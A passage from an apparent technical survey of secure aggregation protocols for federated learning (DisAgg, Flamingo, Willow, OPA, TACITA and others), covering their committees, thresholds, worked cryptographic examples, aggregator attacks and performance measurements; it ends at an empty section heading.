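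This flexibility requires participants to send a lot of data during preparation. Each participant must send every other participant shares as long as a full update, which adds up to 99 updates' worth per participant in a group of 100. LightSecAgg with U fixed at 70 needs only about five. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no scheme that handles every feasible number of dropouts can do much better, since participants must send at least 50.5 updates' worth each on average. The adaptive scheme is therefore most attractive where participants can easily exchange this much data beforehand, for example overnight on Wi-Fi.

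The paper also shows that a scheme able to handle dropouts needs the unmasking round even when all masked updates arrive.

### DisAgg: a committee that adds up the updates

In all these protocols, every participant sends shares to everyone else, so the total number of shares grows with the square of the group's size. Mehmood and colleagues avoid this in DisAgg by having a small committee of participants hold shares for everyone. The aggregator draws the committee at random from the round's participants. The others split their updates into packed shares and send one encrypted share to each committee member through the aggregator. The members add up the shares they receive and return only the totals, from which the aggregator rebuilds the sum of the updates.

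The committee has two thresholds. Up to t_c members can combine their shares of an update without learning anything about it, while any t_r members can rebuild the sum. The difference t_r − t_c is the number of values packed into each sharing. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024), an earlier committee protocol in which members hold shares of keys instead of updates, also has separate thresholds for corruption and reconstruction.

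The calculation that set the thresholds for random neighbours also applies to a random committee. If 10% of 10,000 participants collude and another 10% drop out, a committee of 220 can use t_c = 60 and t_r = 160, and either limit fails with a probability below 2⁻⁴⁰. Each sharing then carries 100 values, so a participant sends 220 shares, each a hundredth as long as its update, for a total of 2.2 times the update's length.

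Neither threshold sets a minimum number of contributors. Committee members are separate from the contributors who submit updates, as tellers are from voters in Benaloh's election. If the aggregator forwarded only Carla's shares, 160 members could help it rebuild her update just as easily as a sum over thousands. The protocol relies on an honest-but-curious aggregator to wait for enough participants. The paper gives this minimum as δN, where δ is the fraction of dropouts the protocol tolerates. That would be only a tenth of the group in this example, so Mehmood and colleagues presumably meant (1 − δ)N.

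A malicious aggregator could also fill the committee with colluders. To guard against this, the paper suggests choosing the members with a public source of randomness that the aggregator doesn't control.

Mehmood and colleagues compared DisAgg with OPA for 100,000 participants and updates of 100,000 entries. They measured computing times on a server and estimated transfer times from the amount of data and typical 5G speeds. The table gives seconds for one training round, with times for participants and committee members averaged per person.

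| | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 51.0 | 14.0 |
| Participant, computing | 27.8 | 6.2 |
| Participant, data transfer | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| Committee member, computing | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| Committee member, data transfer | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Aggregator, computing | 211.2 | 8.9 |
| Total | 298.3 | 65.3 |

DisAgg was 4.6 times as fast as OPA, mainly because the aggregator had much less to compute. Part of the work moved to the committee members, each of whom needed about 19 seconds of computing time instead of a fraction of a second. The advantage depends on the length of the updates. In smaller tests, DisAgg was 3.2 times as fast for updates of 10,000 entries but only 10% faster for 1,000. The sparse-graph protocol and LightSecAgg were slower than both.

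In a test that included training, one round with a language model that had 297,000 trainable parameters took 74 seconds without any protection, 76 seconds with DisAgg and 362 seconds with OPA.

Mehmood and colleagues also predict a 25-fold speed-up for a million participants and a million parameters, based on a timing model rather than a measurement. In that configuration, each committee member would download more than 12 gigabytes per training round, compared with 32 megabytes in OPA. They calculate that a larger committee could reduce the download to 269 megabytes, with the method still three times as fast as OPA. But at 16 bytes per value, that would require at least 59,000 committee members.

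Slow connections are a problem for the same reason. When 40% of the participants had 4G connections and the rest 5G, DisAgg was still 10 to 30% faster than OPA. When the 40% had 3G, DisAgg was 20 to 30% slower, because the committee members took too long to download their shares.

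## Flamingo: a small committee that serves many training rounds

Ma and colleagues give 500 to 10,000 training rounds as the usual range, and Google's keyboard model took 3,000. In Google's 2017 protocol and its sparse-graph successor, participants need new keys and shares for every round. Flamingo, which Ma and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one set-up. A committee of about 60 participants, called decryptors, holds shares of a decryption key and helps unmask the sum in round after round. Everyone else sends one message per round and can then disconnect.

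### Why old keys are dangerous

Suppose Carla uses the same masking key for two rounds of the 2017 protocol. She drops out of the first round, so the aggregator rebuilds her key and computes every seed she shares with others. She stays in the second round, and the aggregator gets her self-mask seed as usual. It can then remove both kinds of mask and read her second update. Deriving a new seed from the old one for each round wouldn't help, because the aggregator could do the same calculation.

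Flamingo uses permanent secrets that the aggregator never learns. Ana and Ben compute a common secret from public keys in a directory. In each round, they feed this secret and the round number into a pseudorandom function to get a new seed. If Ben drops out, the aggregator learns that round's seed, which it cannot use to work out the next one. Because the seeds change each round, participants have to send them encrypted, and the committee helps decrypt only the ones the aggregator needs.

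### A key that nobody holds

The committee uses ElGamal encryption, which is based on the same mathematics as Diffie–Hellman key agreement. The secret key is a number s and the public key is gˢ, where g is a fixed public number. To encrypt a seed h, a participant picks a random number w and sends gʷ and h · (gˢ)ʷ. Anyone who can raise gʷ to the power s can divide the second number by the result to recover h.

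Each committee member holds only a Shamir share of s, raises gʷ to the power of that share and returns the result. The aggregator combines t of these results, using the Lagrange weights as exponents, to get gʷˢ. It can then decrypt this one seed without learning s or any share of it.

Here is an example modulo 23 with g = 2. The powers of 2 repeat after eleven steps, so keys and shares are numbers modulo 11. If the key is 7 and f(x) = 7 + 3x, the first two members hold the shares 10 and 2. The public key is 2⁷, or 13. A participant encrypts the seed 2 with w = 5 and sends 2⁵ = 9 and 2 · 13⁵ = 8. The first member returns 9¹⁰ = 18 and the second returns 9² = 12. Their weights are 2 and −1, so the aggregator computes 18² / 12 = 4 and recovers the seed as 8 / 4 = 2.

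The members generate the key together. Each picks a random number and splits it into shares for the others, then adds up the shares it has received. The key is the sum of the random numbers, and because shares are additive, each member's total is a share of it. Members also publish commitments to their polynomials so that the others can detect a false share.

All these messages pass through the aggregator, so each member signs a list of the contributions it accepts and stops if too few of the lists match. The members also sign the public key, because otherwise the aggregator could send everyone its own public key and decrypt the seeds.

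### One message from each participant

In each round, a participant's message contains:

- its update, hidden by a self-mask and by pairwise masks shared with its neighbours;
- an encrypted share of its self-mask seed for each committee member;
- an ElGamal encryption of each pairwise seed, signed together with the round number.

Participants find their neighbours without exchanging messages, by applying a pseudorandom function to a public random value and each pair of participant numbers. Two participants are neighbours if the output for their pair starts with enough zeros.

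Sharing the pairwise seeds the same way as the self-mask seed would take 1,600 encrypted shares for 40 neighbours and 40 committee members. ElGamal needs only 40 ciphertexts of 64 bytes each. Decrypting them takes more computation, but the committee does this only for dropouts.

After the deadline, the aggregator labels each participant as online or offline. If Carla is online, the committee members release their shares of her self-mask seed. If she is offline, they help decrypt the pairwise seeds she has in common with neighbours who reported. Those neighbours supply the ciphertexts, because Carla may have sent nothing.

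The aggregator might try to get both kinds of seed for the same round by asking for Carla's pairwise seeds during that round and her self-mask seed later. The round numbers in the ciphertexts and signed labels prevent this.

### Counting members and counting contributors

A committee has L = 3ℓ + 1 members, and any ℓ + 1 of them can open a seed. With 61 members, the threshold t is therefore 21. But before releasing anything, each member signs the list of labels and waits until it has 2ℓ + 1 matching signed lists, which is 41 in this example.

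As in Google's protocol, the signatures keep a lying aggregator from getting two different lists approved, which holds in Flamingo as long as no more than 20 committee members collude. Flamingo sets separate thresholds for signatures and unmasking, while Google's protocol uses one for both, so Flamingo's aggregator needs answers from only a third of the committee for the last step.

Flamingo requires η_D + 2δ_D < 1/3, where η_D is the fraction of committee members who collude and δ_D is the fraction who may be absent. Absences count twice because some members may miss key generation and never receive a share, while others may miss a particular round. With ten colluders among 61 members, the committee can lose five members during set-up and five more in a round.

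The minimum number of updates in a sum is separate from these numbers. Honest committee members enforce it by refusing to help unless at least (1 − δ)n of the round's n participants are online, where δ is the largest fraction of dropouts the operator allows. They also check that shared masks connect all online participants, and that each participant has enough online neighbours to make it very unlikely that all those neighbours collude.

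With 1,000 participants, 10% dropouts and 10% colluders, every sum therefore includes at least 800 honest updates, although 21 committee members are enough to recover the seeds. The aggregator can't get below this minimum by labelling absent participants as online, because the masks those participants share with others would then remain in the total.

If 20% of 5,000 participants collude and 20% drop out, a lying aggregator can learn only one sum, over at least 3,000 honest updates, because committee members see the whole list. In the sparse-graph protocol, it could learn two sums. Flamingo's guarantee assumes that the committee itself stays within its limit on colluders and absences.

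### What capturing the committee would reveal

If 21 of the 61 members collude with the aggregator, they can rebuild s. The aggregator can then decrypt every pairwise seed, including those in messages it stored from earlier rounds. It already receives the self-mask seeds of everyone who reports, so it can read every individual update from the training run. In the 2017 protocol, colluding with enough participants in one round exposes only that round's updates.

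The aggregator must therefore not choose the committee. If 1% of 10,000 participants collude with it, it could fill all 61 seats from those 100 accomplices. A random draw would put fewer than one of them on the committee on average. Flamingo draws the committee using a random value from a trusted source, such as Cloudflare's public randomness service, and everyone can use that value to work out who the members are.

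The aggregator should not choose the random value used to draw the committee, because it could try many values and keep the one that selects the most colluders. If 10% of participants collude, a random committee of 61 has at least 21 colluders in about two of every ten million draws. An aggregator testing values on its own computer would need about five million attempts to find such a committee. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), which builds on Flamingo, also relies on trusted public randomness for the draw.

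Ma and colleagues calculate that, with 1% colluders and 1% absences, a committee of 60 breaks their one-third limit with a probability of at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. For a committee of 120, the bound is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. By the same formula, a bound below one in a trillion requires 151 members, or about 1,080 if 20% of participants collude. The formula overstates the risk, especially when colluders are rare, but a committee of 60 is clearly designed for a population with few colluders.

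As with random neighbours, the calculation fails if the attacker can pick its targets after the draw. Anyone who knows the random value can tell which 61 phones to attack, and needs to break into only 21 of them. Ma and colleagues leave such attackers to future work.

Committees change at regular intervals to spread the work. Each old member splits its share among the new members, who combine what they receive into new shares of the same key. An attacker can't combine old shares with new ones to reach the threshold. But each draw gives colluders another chance to reach the threshold within one committee, and doing so once exposes the whole training run.

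Cui, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Chu-ko-nu*, argue that the handover is also not guaranteed to succeed when phones can join and leave freely. In their version, members redistribute the components that add up to the key.

### Flamingo's experiments

Ma and colleagues tested Flamingo on a 40-processor server, using a simulated network with delays between distant devices. In the main test, 1,000 participants out of 10,000 sent updates of 16,000 entries, with a committee of 60. Ten rounds, including Flamingo's set-up and one handover, took a third as long as with the older sparse-graph protocol. The comparison favours the older protocol because they simplified its set-up to make it faster, possibly making it less secure.

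Flamingo was faster because it has three steps per round instead of six, and the aggregator waited up to 10 seconds for replies in each step. Only the first of Flamingo's steps involves all the participants. Its aggregator did have more to compute, as unmasking took 2.3 seconds of computing time, compared with 0.76 in the sparse-graph protocol. When Ma and colleagues shortened the wait to 5 seconds, more participants dropped out, and the extra recovery work used up most of the time saved.

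They also trained two image classifiers with 128 participants per round, allowing for 1% dropouts.

| | EMNIST, 8,000 parameters | CIFAR-100, 500,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds until accuracy levelled off | about 150 | about 200 |
| Speed compared with the sparse-graph protocol | 5.5 times as fast | 4.8 times as fast |
| Time compared with unprotected training | 1.4 times as long | 1.7 times as long |

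For EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, this meant about 40 minutes instead of three and a half hours. The protection had no measurable effect on accuracy.

In the main test, an ordinary participant needed 0.22 seconds of computing time per round. A committee member needed another 0.66 seconds and transferred slightly more data than one update contains. Generating the key took less than 10 seconds, including 2 seconds of computing for each member.

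Dropouts add the most to committee members' work. With 1,000 participants and 40 neighbours each, if 1% drop out, each member opens about 990 shares of self-mask seeds and computes about 400 partial decryptions. If 10% drop out, each member opens about 900 shares and computes about 3,600 partial decryptions. Partial decryption is much slower than opening a share, so a committee of phones could struggle when many participants drop out.

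### Permanent keys without a committee

A year before Flamingo, Mansouri, Önen and Ben Jaballah (2022), in *Learning from Failures*, had described another way to reuse keys. They adapted an encryption scheme that Marc Joye and Benoît Libert published in 2013. A participant with the permanent key k encrypts an input x in round τ as

(1 + xN) · H(τ)ᵏ (mod N²),

where N is the product of two secret primes and H(τ) is a number that everyone computes from the round number.

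When the aggregator multiplies the ciphertexts, the product of the first factors encodes the sum of the inputs. With N = 15, for example, the inputs 2 and 3 give 31 · 46 = 1,426, which is 76 modulo 225, or 1 + 5 · 15. The second factors combine into H(τ) raised to the sum of the keys. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret that one adds to its key and the other subtracts, so the keys add up to zero and this factor becomes 1. The participants set up this cancellation once, in their keys, instead of creating new masks every round as in Google's protocol.

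If Carla drops out, the remaining keys don't add up to zero. The other participants hold shares of her key from the set-up. Each raises H(τ) to the power of its share, and the aggregator combines t of the results into an encryption of zero under Carla's key, which takes the place of her missing message. If several people are missing, each participant first adds up its shares of their keys and still sends only one result per ciphertext. Nobody rebuilds a key, so Carla can use hers again in the next round.

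The aggregator could still use this factor to decrypt a late message, so participants add a self-mask and share its seed afresh in every round.

The threshold t is set relative to all n participants, as in Google's protocol. Mansouri and colleagues require t to be above n/2 if the aggregator is honest but curious and above 2n/3 if it lies. In the second case, the protocol tolerates up to n/3 − 1 failures, or 199 of 600 participants. Participants also refuse to help with a sum over fewer than t participants.

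Mansouri and colleagues compared a single-threaded Python prototype with their own version of Google's protocol. With 600 participants and 100,000 entries, each participant needed 10.5 seconds per round if nobody failed, while Google's protocol took 5.5 times as long. The prototype's time rose to 35.5 seconds when 10% of participants failed and was almost the same when 30% failed. Set-up took each participant 9.6 seconds, which is negligible when spread over 1,000 rounds.

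The aggregator's work also increases sharply once any participant fails. With 600 participants and only 10,000 entries, the aggregator took 41 seconds without failures, 1,358 seconds with 10% failing and 962 seconds with 30% failing. Google's protocol was faster at 10% because Flamingo combines results in the exponent, which is slow. The prototype used a 1,024-bit N, which is shorter than current security standards allow, so a secure version would take longer.

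The scheme suits a fixed group, such as a few hundred hospitals, better than a large population of phones. Its keys cancel only when summed over everyone who registered, so anyone not selected for a round counts as a failure. If the aggregator picked 1,000 of 10,000 registered phones, 90% would count as failures. Flamingo avoids this problem because the neighbours and their masks change with each round's selection.

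### Fixed membership and later designs

Flamingo still requires a complete list of participants before training starts, and a PKI that stores their keys and keeps out fake participants. The calculation for the committee depends on the fraction of registered participants who collude, so an aggregator that could register thousands of its own phones would get some of them onto the committee even if members were selected fairly.

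Sultan, Camtepe and colleagues point out in *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) that permanent secrets carry another risk. If Carla's long-term key leaks, an attacker can recompute her pairwise masks for every past and future round. The aggregator also learns her self-mask seed whenever she reports, so with the leaked key it could read all her updates.

In their own protocol, participants choose new random masks in every round and can join or leave at any time. A few intermediate servers replace the committee. Each participant sends a differently masked copy of its update to every intermediate server and to the aggregator. The masks cancel when all the copies are added. The servers add up the copies they receive and pass on only the totals.

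Here t is the minimum number of contributors, and the servers check that it is met. The number of helpers is fixed because every server must respond. One honest intermediate server is therefore enough to keep individual updates hidden, but the round stops if any server fails.

Sultan and colleagues measured about 8 milliseconds of computing time per participant for updates of 50,000 entries, or 49 milliseconds with protection against malicious servers. But with ten intermediate servers, each participant must upload eleven vectors, each as long as its update.

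*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) keeps Flamingo's committee and its three steps per round. It can produce a correct sum even if some participants try to disrupt it, which Flamingo does not guarantee. In exchange, Armadillo's privacy proof covers only an honest-but-curious aggregator.

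## Willow and its successors: one message per participant and a separate count

Flamingo's participants send only one message per round, but the protocol needs a complete list of them in advance. This is awkward when phones connect whenever they are idle and have data to report. If ten suitable phones check in per second, gathering 10,000 takes almost 17 minutes, and by then some of the first will have gone offline.

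*Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google protocol without pairwise masks. A phone sends its message whenever it is ready and can then disconnect. Neither the phone nor the aggregator needs a list of the other contributors in advance. The designers intended the protocol for training, where a sum might include thousands of updates, and for usage statistics, where it might include billions of reports collected over a week. The paper appeared at the CRYPTO conference in 2025.

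A small committee still helps decrypt the result. But its members have no list of participants, so they can't tell how many people's data the result contains. Willow therefore has a separate group check the number.

### Two ciphertexts in one message

Each participant draws a fresh key and sends two ciphertexts. One is its update, encrypted under that key. The other is the key, encrypted so that only the committee can decrypt it. As in Flamingo, the committee members are called decryptors.

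Both kinds of ciphertext are additive. When the aggregator adds up the encrypted updates, it gets the sum of the updates, encrypted under the sum of the keys. It also adds up the encrypted keys, which gives an encryption of that sum of keys. The committee decrypts this one ciphertext, and the aggregator uses the sum of the keys to decrypt the sum of the updates.

The updates are encrypted in much the same way as with the lattice masks in *ACORN*. An update x becomes

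c = a · k + T · e + x (mod q),

where a is public, k is the key, e is a little random noise and T is larger than any possible sum. In practice these are long polynomials, but single numbers show how it works. Suppose q = 997, a = 321 and T = 100. Ana's update is 12, her key is 2 and her noise is 1, so she sends 642 + 100 + 12 = 754. Ben's update is 30, his key is −1 and his noise is 1, so he sends −321 + 100 + 30 = −191, or 806 modulo 997. The two ciphertexts add up to 563 modulo 997. The committee reveals that the keys add up to 1, so the aggregator subtracts 321 and gets 242. Dividing by 100 leaves a remainder of 42, the sum of the two updates.

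A key has a few thousand entries, while an update can have millions. The decryptors handle only keys, so their work doesn't grow with the size of the model. Flamingo's ElGamal encryption would work poorly here because its additive version leaves the total in an exponent, and the aggregator would have to solve a discrete logarithm for every entry of the summed key. Willow therefore encrypts the keys with a second lattice scheme.

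### Why the aggregator may learn the sum of the keys

In the example, the aggregator learns that Ana's and Ben's keys add up to 1. This would reveal nothing about either key if the keys were uniformly random modulo 997, but Willow draws the entries of a key from a narrow bell curve around zero, so a total reveals something. For example, if every entry lay between −5 and 5 and two people's entries added up to 10, both would have to be 5.

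Bell-Clark and colleagues prove that this leak is harmless. They use a result by Kim and colleagues about a problem called Hint-RLWE, in which an attacker sees an encryption and a hint consisting of its key and noise, each with an independent random value added. Even with the hint, the encryption is as hard to break as an ordinary one whose keys and noise have about half the spread. In Willow, the other honest participants' keys serve as the random value added to the key. Roughly doubling the spread therefore makes up for the leak.

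*ACORN* dealt with the same leak by drawing keys uniformly from the full range. According to Bell-Clark and colleagues, Willow's smaller keys reduce communication by up to 50%.

The argument holds only if the sum includes the key of at least one other honest participant. If all the other keys belong to colluders, the aggregator can subtract them to recover the victim's key.

### Why participants must prove that they know their keys

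Suppose Ana and Ben have sent in their encrypted keys, and Dan is colluding with someone who can see everything that reaches the aggregator. Dan adds Ana's and Ben's ciphertexts together, reverses the sign and submits the result as his own encrypted key. He can't read what is inside, and he doesn't need to. Then Carla sends hers. The four keys add up to

k_Ana + k_Ben − (k_Ana + k_Ben) + k_Carla = k_Carla,

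so the committee opens Carla's key, thinking that it is opening a sum over four people. The aggregator doesn't have to break any rules for this attack to work. It is enough that Dan does.

Each participant must therefore attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the participant knows the key inside its ciphertext without revealing the key. Dan can't produce one for a ciphertext he made by combining other people's. The proof doesn't depend on the update, so a phone can prepare it before having any data to report.

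Willow's security proof set too weak a requirement for these zero-knowledge proofs. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that the proofs must be "simulation extractable", which means roughly that nobody can produce a valid new proof without knowing the key, even after seeing many other proofs. Otherwise Dan might be able to rework Ana's and Ben's proofs into one that fits his combined ciphertext. Three of the six people who reported this gap had also worked on Willow.

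### What the committee's threshold counts

Bell-Clark and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the decryptors collude with the aggregator. They used 100 decryptors in their experiments, but the protocol also works with three organisations as decryptors, or with a single server that doesn't collude with the aggregator. They leave open how an operator should choose the decryptors.

Each decryptor creates a secret key and a public key. The public keys add up to the committee's public key, which participants use to encrypt their own keys. Each decryptor must also prove that it knows its secret key. Otherwise, a dishonest decryptor could wait for the others' public keys and choose a public key that cancels them out, as Dan did.

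To open a ciphertext, the aggregator needs a partial decryption from every decryptor. Some will be absent, so during set-up each decryptor uses Shamir's scheme to split its secret key among the others. If one is missing, any t of the others can help rebuild its key.

The threshold t therefore counts decryptors. A committee of m decryptors can withstand a lying aggregator and up to 2t − m − 1 colluding members. This restates the condition 2t > m + n_C from Google's 2017 protocol, where n_C is the number of colluders. With 100 decryptors and t = 75, the committee withstands 49 colluders and can finish with 25 members absent.

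The committee decrypts the sum in two steps. First, each decryptor sends its partial decryption in encrypted form and splits the key among the committee. Then the decryptors release their shares of these keys. This prevents a colluder from seeing the result before deciding whether to let the run fail.

Decryptors and verifiers need a PKI to exchange messages securely through the aggregator, but ordinary participants need only the committee's public key.

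### Why a higher threshold would not protect Carla

The decryptors receive a single ciphertext. An encryption of one person's key has the same form and length as an encryption of the sum of a thousand keys, and nobody can tell the two apart without decrypting them. A malicious aggregator could therefore submit Carla's encrypted key on its own. The decryptors would follow the protocol and decrypt it, even if all 100 of them were honest and t were 100.

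The aggregator could also submit two totals that differ only by Carla's key, or count her contribution many times. Suppose it adds Ana's 12 and Ben's 30 once each, but Carla's 25 a thousand times. The total is 25,042, and if the modulus is larger than that, the aggregator can read off Carla's 25 and the others' combined 42.

In Google's 2017 protocol and in Flamingo, the helpers see a list of contributors and refuse to help if it is too short. Willow's decryptors could make a similar check by downloading all the encrypted keys and adding them up themselves. But each encrypted key is 46 to 287 kilobytes, depending on the size of the group and of the update, so for a million participants they would have to download at least 46 gigabytes.

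### The verifiers and their tree

Willow's decryptors instead decrypt a ciphertext only if a group of verifiers has signed it. The verifiers hold no secrets. They check a public record that the aggregator must produce, and anyone else can check it too.

The record contains commitments instead of ciphertexts. A commitment is a short value computed from a long vector, and nobody can feasibly find a second vector that gives the same value. Willow uses Pedersen commitments, which are additive. In a toy version modulo 23, the commitment to a pair (u, v) is 2ᵘ · 3ᵛ. If Ana's encrypted key is (4, 7), its commitment is 9, and if Ben's is (9, 2), its commitment is 8. The two ciphertexts add up to (2, 9), because the powers of 2 and 3 repeat every eleven steps. A verifier who has only the commitments and this total can check the total by multiplying 9 by 8, which gives 3 modulo 23, and confirming that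 2² · 3⁹ also gives 3.

The check works as follows:

1. Each participant has a number and builds it into its zero-knowledge proof, so the proof is invalid under any other number.
2. The aggregator puts the commitment to each encrypted key, together with its proof, on a leaf of a binary tree, in order of the participants' numbers. Each node above the leaves holds the combined commitment of the two nodes below it.
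3. The verifiers check every proof, check that no number appears twice, and check that the commitment at the top matches the ciphertext the aggregator wants to open.
4. If everything is correct, they sign the ciphertext. They never sign a second one in the same run.

If the aggregator presents a lone key as a sum over a thousand, the key fails this test because the commitments don't add up. If it honestly presents the key as a sum over one, the verifiers can see that the tree has only one leaf. They can therefore enforce a minimum group size by refusing to sign a tree with too few leaves.

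Willow's formal guarantee doesn't include a minimum number of contributions per sum, and it allows a malicious aggregator to leave out any honest participants it chooses. Bell-Clark and colleagues mention a minimum only as something the verifiers could check. An operator who wants at least 1,000 contributions in every sum therefore has to give the verifiers that number, which is independent of the number of decryptors and of t.

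### Sharing out the checking

Checking each contribution takes about 1.5 kilobytes of data and up to 0.4 seconds, whatever the length of the update. For a million participants, that is 1.5 gigabytes and about 113 hours of computing, far too much for one phone.

Bell-Clark and colleagues describe two ways to divide the work. In the stricter one, random groups of verifiers each check one stretch of the leaves, and the decryptors wait for enough signatures from every group. Each group must be large enough to almost certainly have enough honest members. Fewer than half of the verifiers must be colluding, as with the decryptors. If the same people do both jobs, the colluding fractions in the two roles must add up to less than half.

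Verifiers can reduce their computing by each checking leaves at random. If honest verifiers make s checks of w leaves each in a tree with n leaves, a single false leaf goes undetected with probability (1 − w/n)ˢ, which is at most e^(−ws/n). To catch a cheating aggregator 90% of the time, honest verifiers must together check about 2.3 times as many leaves as the tree has. With a million participants and 100 verifiers, half of them honest, this takes each verifier about five hours of computing. With 1,000 verifiers, it takes about half an hour. A 90% chance of being caught may be enough to deter a company with a reputation to lose, but an intruder who has taken over the server might well accept that risk.

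*WillowFold* removes most of this work. Each time the aggregator adds a contribution, it updates a single proof that everything so far has been correct, a technique called proof-carrying data. The committee checks only the final proof, so its work grows with the logarithm of the number of participants. Hafezi and colleagues report that for eight million participants, the proof takes less than 60 kilobytes and the committee can check it in under a second. With Willow's original tree, the verifiers would have to download about 12 gigabytes and use 38 days of computing time between them. The aggregator also stores only a four-byte number for each participant, or 32 megabytes in total, instead of every participant's proof.

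### What Willow costs

The table shows the times and message sizes that Bell-Clark and colleagues measured for updates of different lengths.

| Entries in the update | Participant encrypts | Participant uploads | Aggregator adds one contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 ms | 53 KB | 0.02 ms |
| 100,000 | 8.5 ms | 494 KB | 0.04 ms |
| 10,000,000 | 260 ms | 38 MB | 3.3 ms |

The zero-knowledge proofs take much longer than the encryption. A participant needs up to 1.8 seconds to produce one, and the aggregator needs up to 407 milliseconds to check it. By comparison, Flamingo's aggregator needed about 2.5 milliseconds of computing per participant in a group of 1,000.

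Bell-Clark and colleagues argue that this is affordable, since the aggregator can check each proof as it arrives and spread the work over many processors. They calculated that a sum over a million participants would cost less than 50 cents at 2024 cloud prices. They also expected to make the proofs faster, because their software lacked several known optimisations.

The upload for 100,000 entries stays under 500 kilobytes only for smaller groups. According to the paper's parameters, the two ciphertexts take 441 kilobytes with 1,000 participants and 683 kilobytes with ten million, because larger sums need more room.

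Each decryptor transfers about 124 kilobytes. The verifiers' traffic grows with the number of participants, like that of Flamingo's committee, but Willow can spread the work by adding verifiers. If the number of verifiers grows with the square root of the number of participants, each committee member transfers less data than in Flamingo once there are more than 100,000 participants, even when the verifiers check every leaf.

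### OPA: a new committee for every sum

OPA, the committee protocol that Mehmood and colleagues used as a benchmark for DisAgg, appeared at the same conference as Willow. Like Willow, it needs only one message from each participant, but it has no long-lived committee key. A participant draws a random seed, expands it into a mask and adds the mask to its update. It then splits the seed into shares, encrypts one for each committee member and sends the masked update and encrypted shares to the aggregator, which forwards the shares to the committee.

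As with *ACORN*'s lattice masks, the sum of the masks nearly equals the mask generated from the sum of the seeds. Each committee member adds up its shares and sends the total to the aggregator, which rebuilds the sum of the seeds, expands it once and subtracts the result. The committee members also send only one message each. They keep nothing afterwards, so the next sum can have a different committee.

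*OPA* has no verifiers and no signed lists. If t of the committee's m members can collude, rebuilding the sum of the seeds must require more than (m + t)/2 shares. As in Google's 2017 protocol, this bound prevents an aggregator from getting enough answers for more than one group of participants by telling members different things about who took part. Participants also tie their shares to a particular model and training round, so the aggregator can't ask a later committee about the same message.

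Unlike Willow's decryptors, an OPA committee member can count the participants it serves, because it receives a separate share from each. According to the paper, a malicious aggregator learns only a sum over at least a fraction 1 − δ − η of the online participants, where δ is the fraction who drop out and η the fraction who are corrupt. With 1,000 participants, 10% dropping out and 10% corrupt, the minimum is 800. The fractions of corrupt and absent committee members must add up to less than a third, whereas Willow's limit of just under half applies only to corruption.

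Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou make three objections to Willow:

- The decryptors need a two-step set-up, and it is unclear how to avoid repeating it for every sum.
- They also need two steps to open the result, while OPA's committee needs one.
- Willow needs verifiers as well as decryptors.

Willow's details support the first objection, at least for a lying aggregator. In the version designed for that case, each participant hides its update under an additional mask and encrypts the mask's seed with a second committee key. The security proof requires this mask because it faces the same difficulty with a lying aggregator as the proof of the 2017 protocol. At the end of the run, the decryptors give the aggregator the second secret key. The first encryption still hides each update, but the committee needs a new key for the next run. The aggregator also learns the main secret key of any decryptor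 who was absent. One absence does little harm, because the committee's key is the sum of all its members' keys. But if the committee kept the same keys over many runs, the aggregator could gradually collect them.

In return, Willow's messages don't get longer when the committee grows, because a participant encrypts its key only once. An OPA participant sends a separate share to each committee member it deals with. With 20,000 participants and updates of 50,000 entries, each OPA participant sends 2.36 megabytes. That is almost five times what a Willow participant sends for updates twice as long, though the group sizes may differ. LERNA, an earlier protocol with one message per round, requires only 0.91 megabytes in the same setting, but each participant must first send about two gigabytes of shares to a fixed committee. A LERNA participant therefore sends less in total than an OPA participant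 only after more than 1,300 rounds.

The aggregator does less computing in OPA than in Willow. With 1,000 participants, OPA's aggregator needed only 0.31 seconds of computing, while checking the participants' proofs in Willow takes up to 407 seconds on one processor. Mehmood and colleagues nevertheless criticise OPA for its "substantial cryptographic and computational overhead", though their own faster protocol, DisAgg, doesn't protect against a lying aggregator.

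### TACITA: is a count enough?

In *TACITA*, Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues (2025) argue that both Willow and OPA "allow the server to manipulate the aggregation". They conclude that both can offer at most differential privacy, which is weaker than full privacy and relies on adding noise to the result.

In Madathil and Chase's protocol, described in *Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, participants sign their inputs. The aggregator combines these signatures into a single short one, which proves that the encrypted total comes from signed inputs. Participants and committee members each send exactly one message, and the size of a participant's message doesn't depend on the size of the group or the committee. However, the protocol requires a public-key infrastructure (PKI) that covers every participant.

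If "manipulate" means altering or repeating an honest person's contribution, the charge doesn't apply to the full version of Willow. The proofs stop the aggregator from deriving new ciphertexts from old ones, and the verifiers ensure that each contribution enters the sum at most once. Willow's simpler version without verifiers is open to such manipulation, but it is meant only for an aggregator that follows the rules.

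The aggregator can still choose who is in the sum. Suppose the verifiers require 1,000 contributions. The aggregator ignores every honest participant except Carla and invents 999 others and their updates. It encrypts their keys correctly, so the proofs are valid, the numbers all differ and the tree has 1,000 leaves. The verifiers sign, the decryptors open the sum of the keys, and the aggregator subtracts the 999 invented updates to get Carla's.

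This attack doesn't violate Willow's stated guarantee, which allows the aggregator to drop honest participants and all participants but one to be corrupt. Bell-Clark and colleagues write that such Sybil attacks are unavoidable if nobody can check who the participants are, and they suggest adding noise as a remedy. So Madathil and colleagues are right that, without noise, Willow doesn't protect Carla from a malicious aggregator that can invent participants.

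A PKI limits the number of fake participants, provided the aggregator can't register phones of its own. If at most 100 registered participants collude and every sum must include at least 1,000 registered participants, at least 900 of those included are honest. A PKI doesn't force the aggregator to include any particular participant, and Bell-Clark and colleagues point out that no protocol can do so if participants send one message and leave.

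Willow could use such a directory too, because participants can sign their messages and the verifiers could check the signatures. The two groups therefore disagree more about whether a directory of all participants is realistic than about cryptography. Bell-Clark and colleagues consider it impractical for a large population of phones that join and leave. A directory of a few hundred hospitals would be easy to set up, so TACITA's stronger guarantee requires little extra effort there.

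This criticism fits OPA less well, because OPA specifies a minimum number of honest inputs and relies on a PKI or authenticated channels.

### Google's 2026 system

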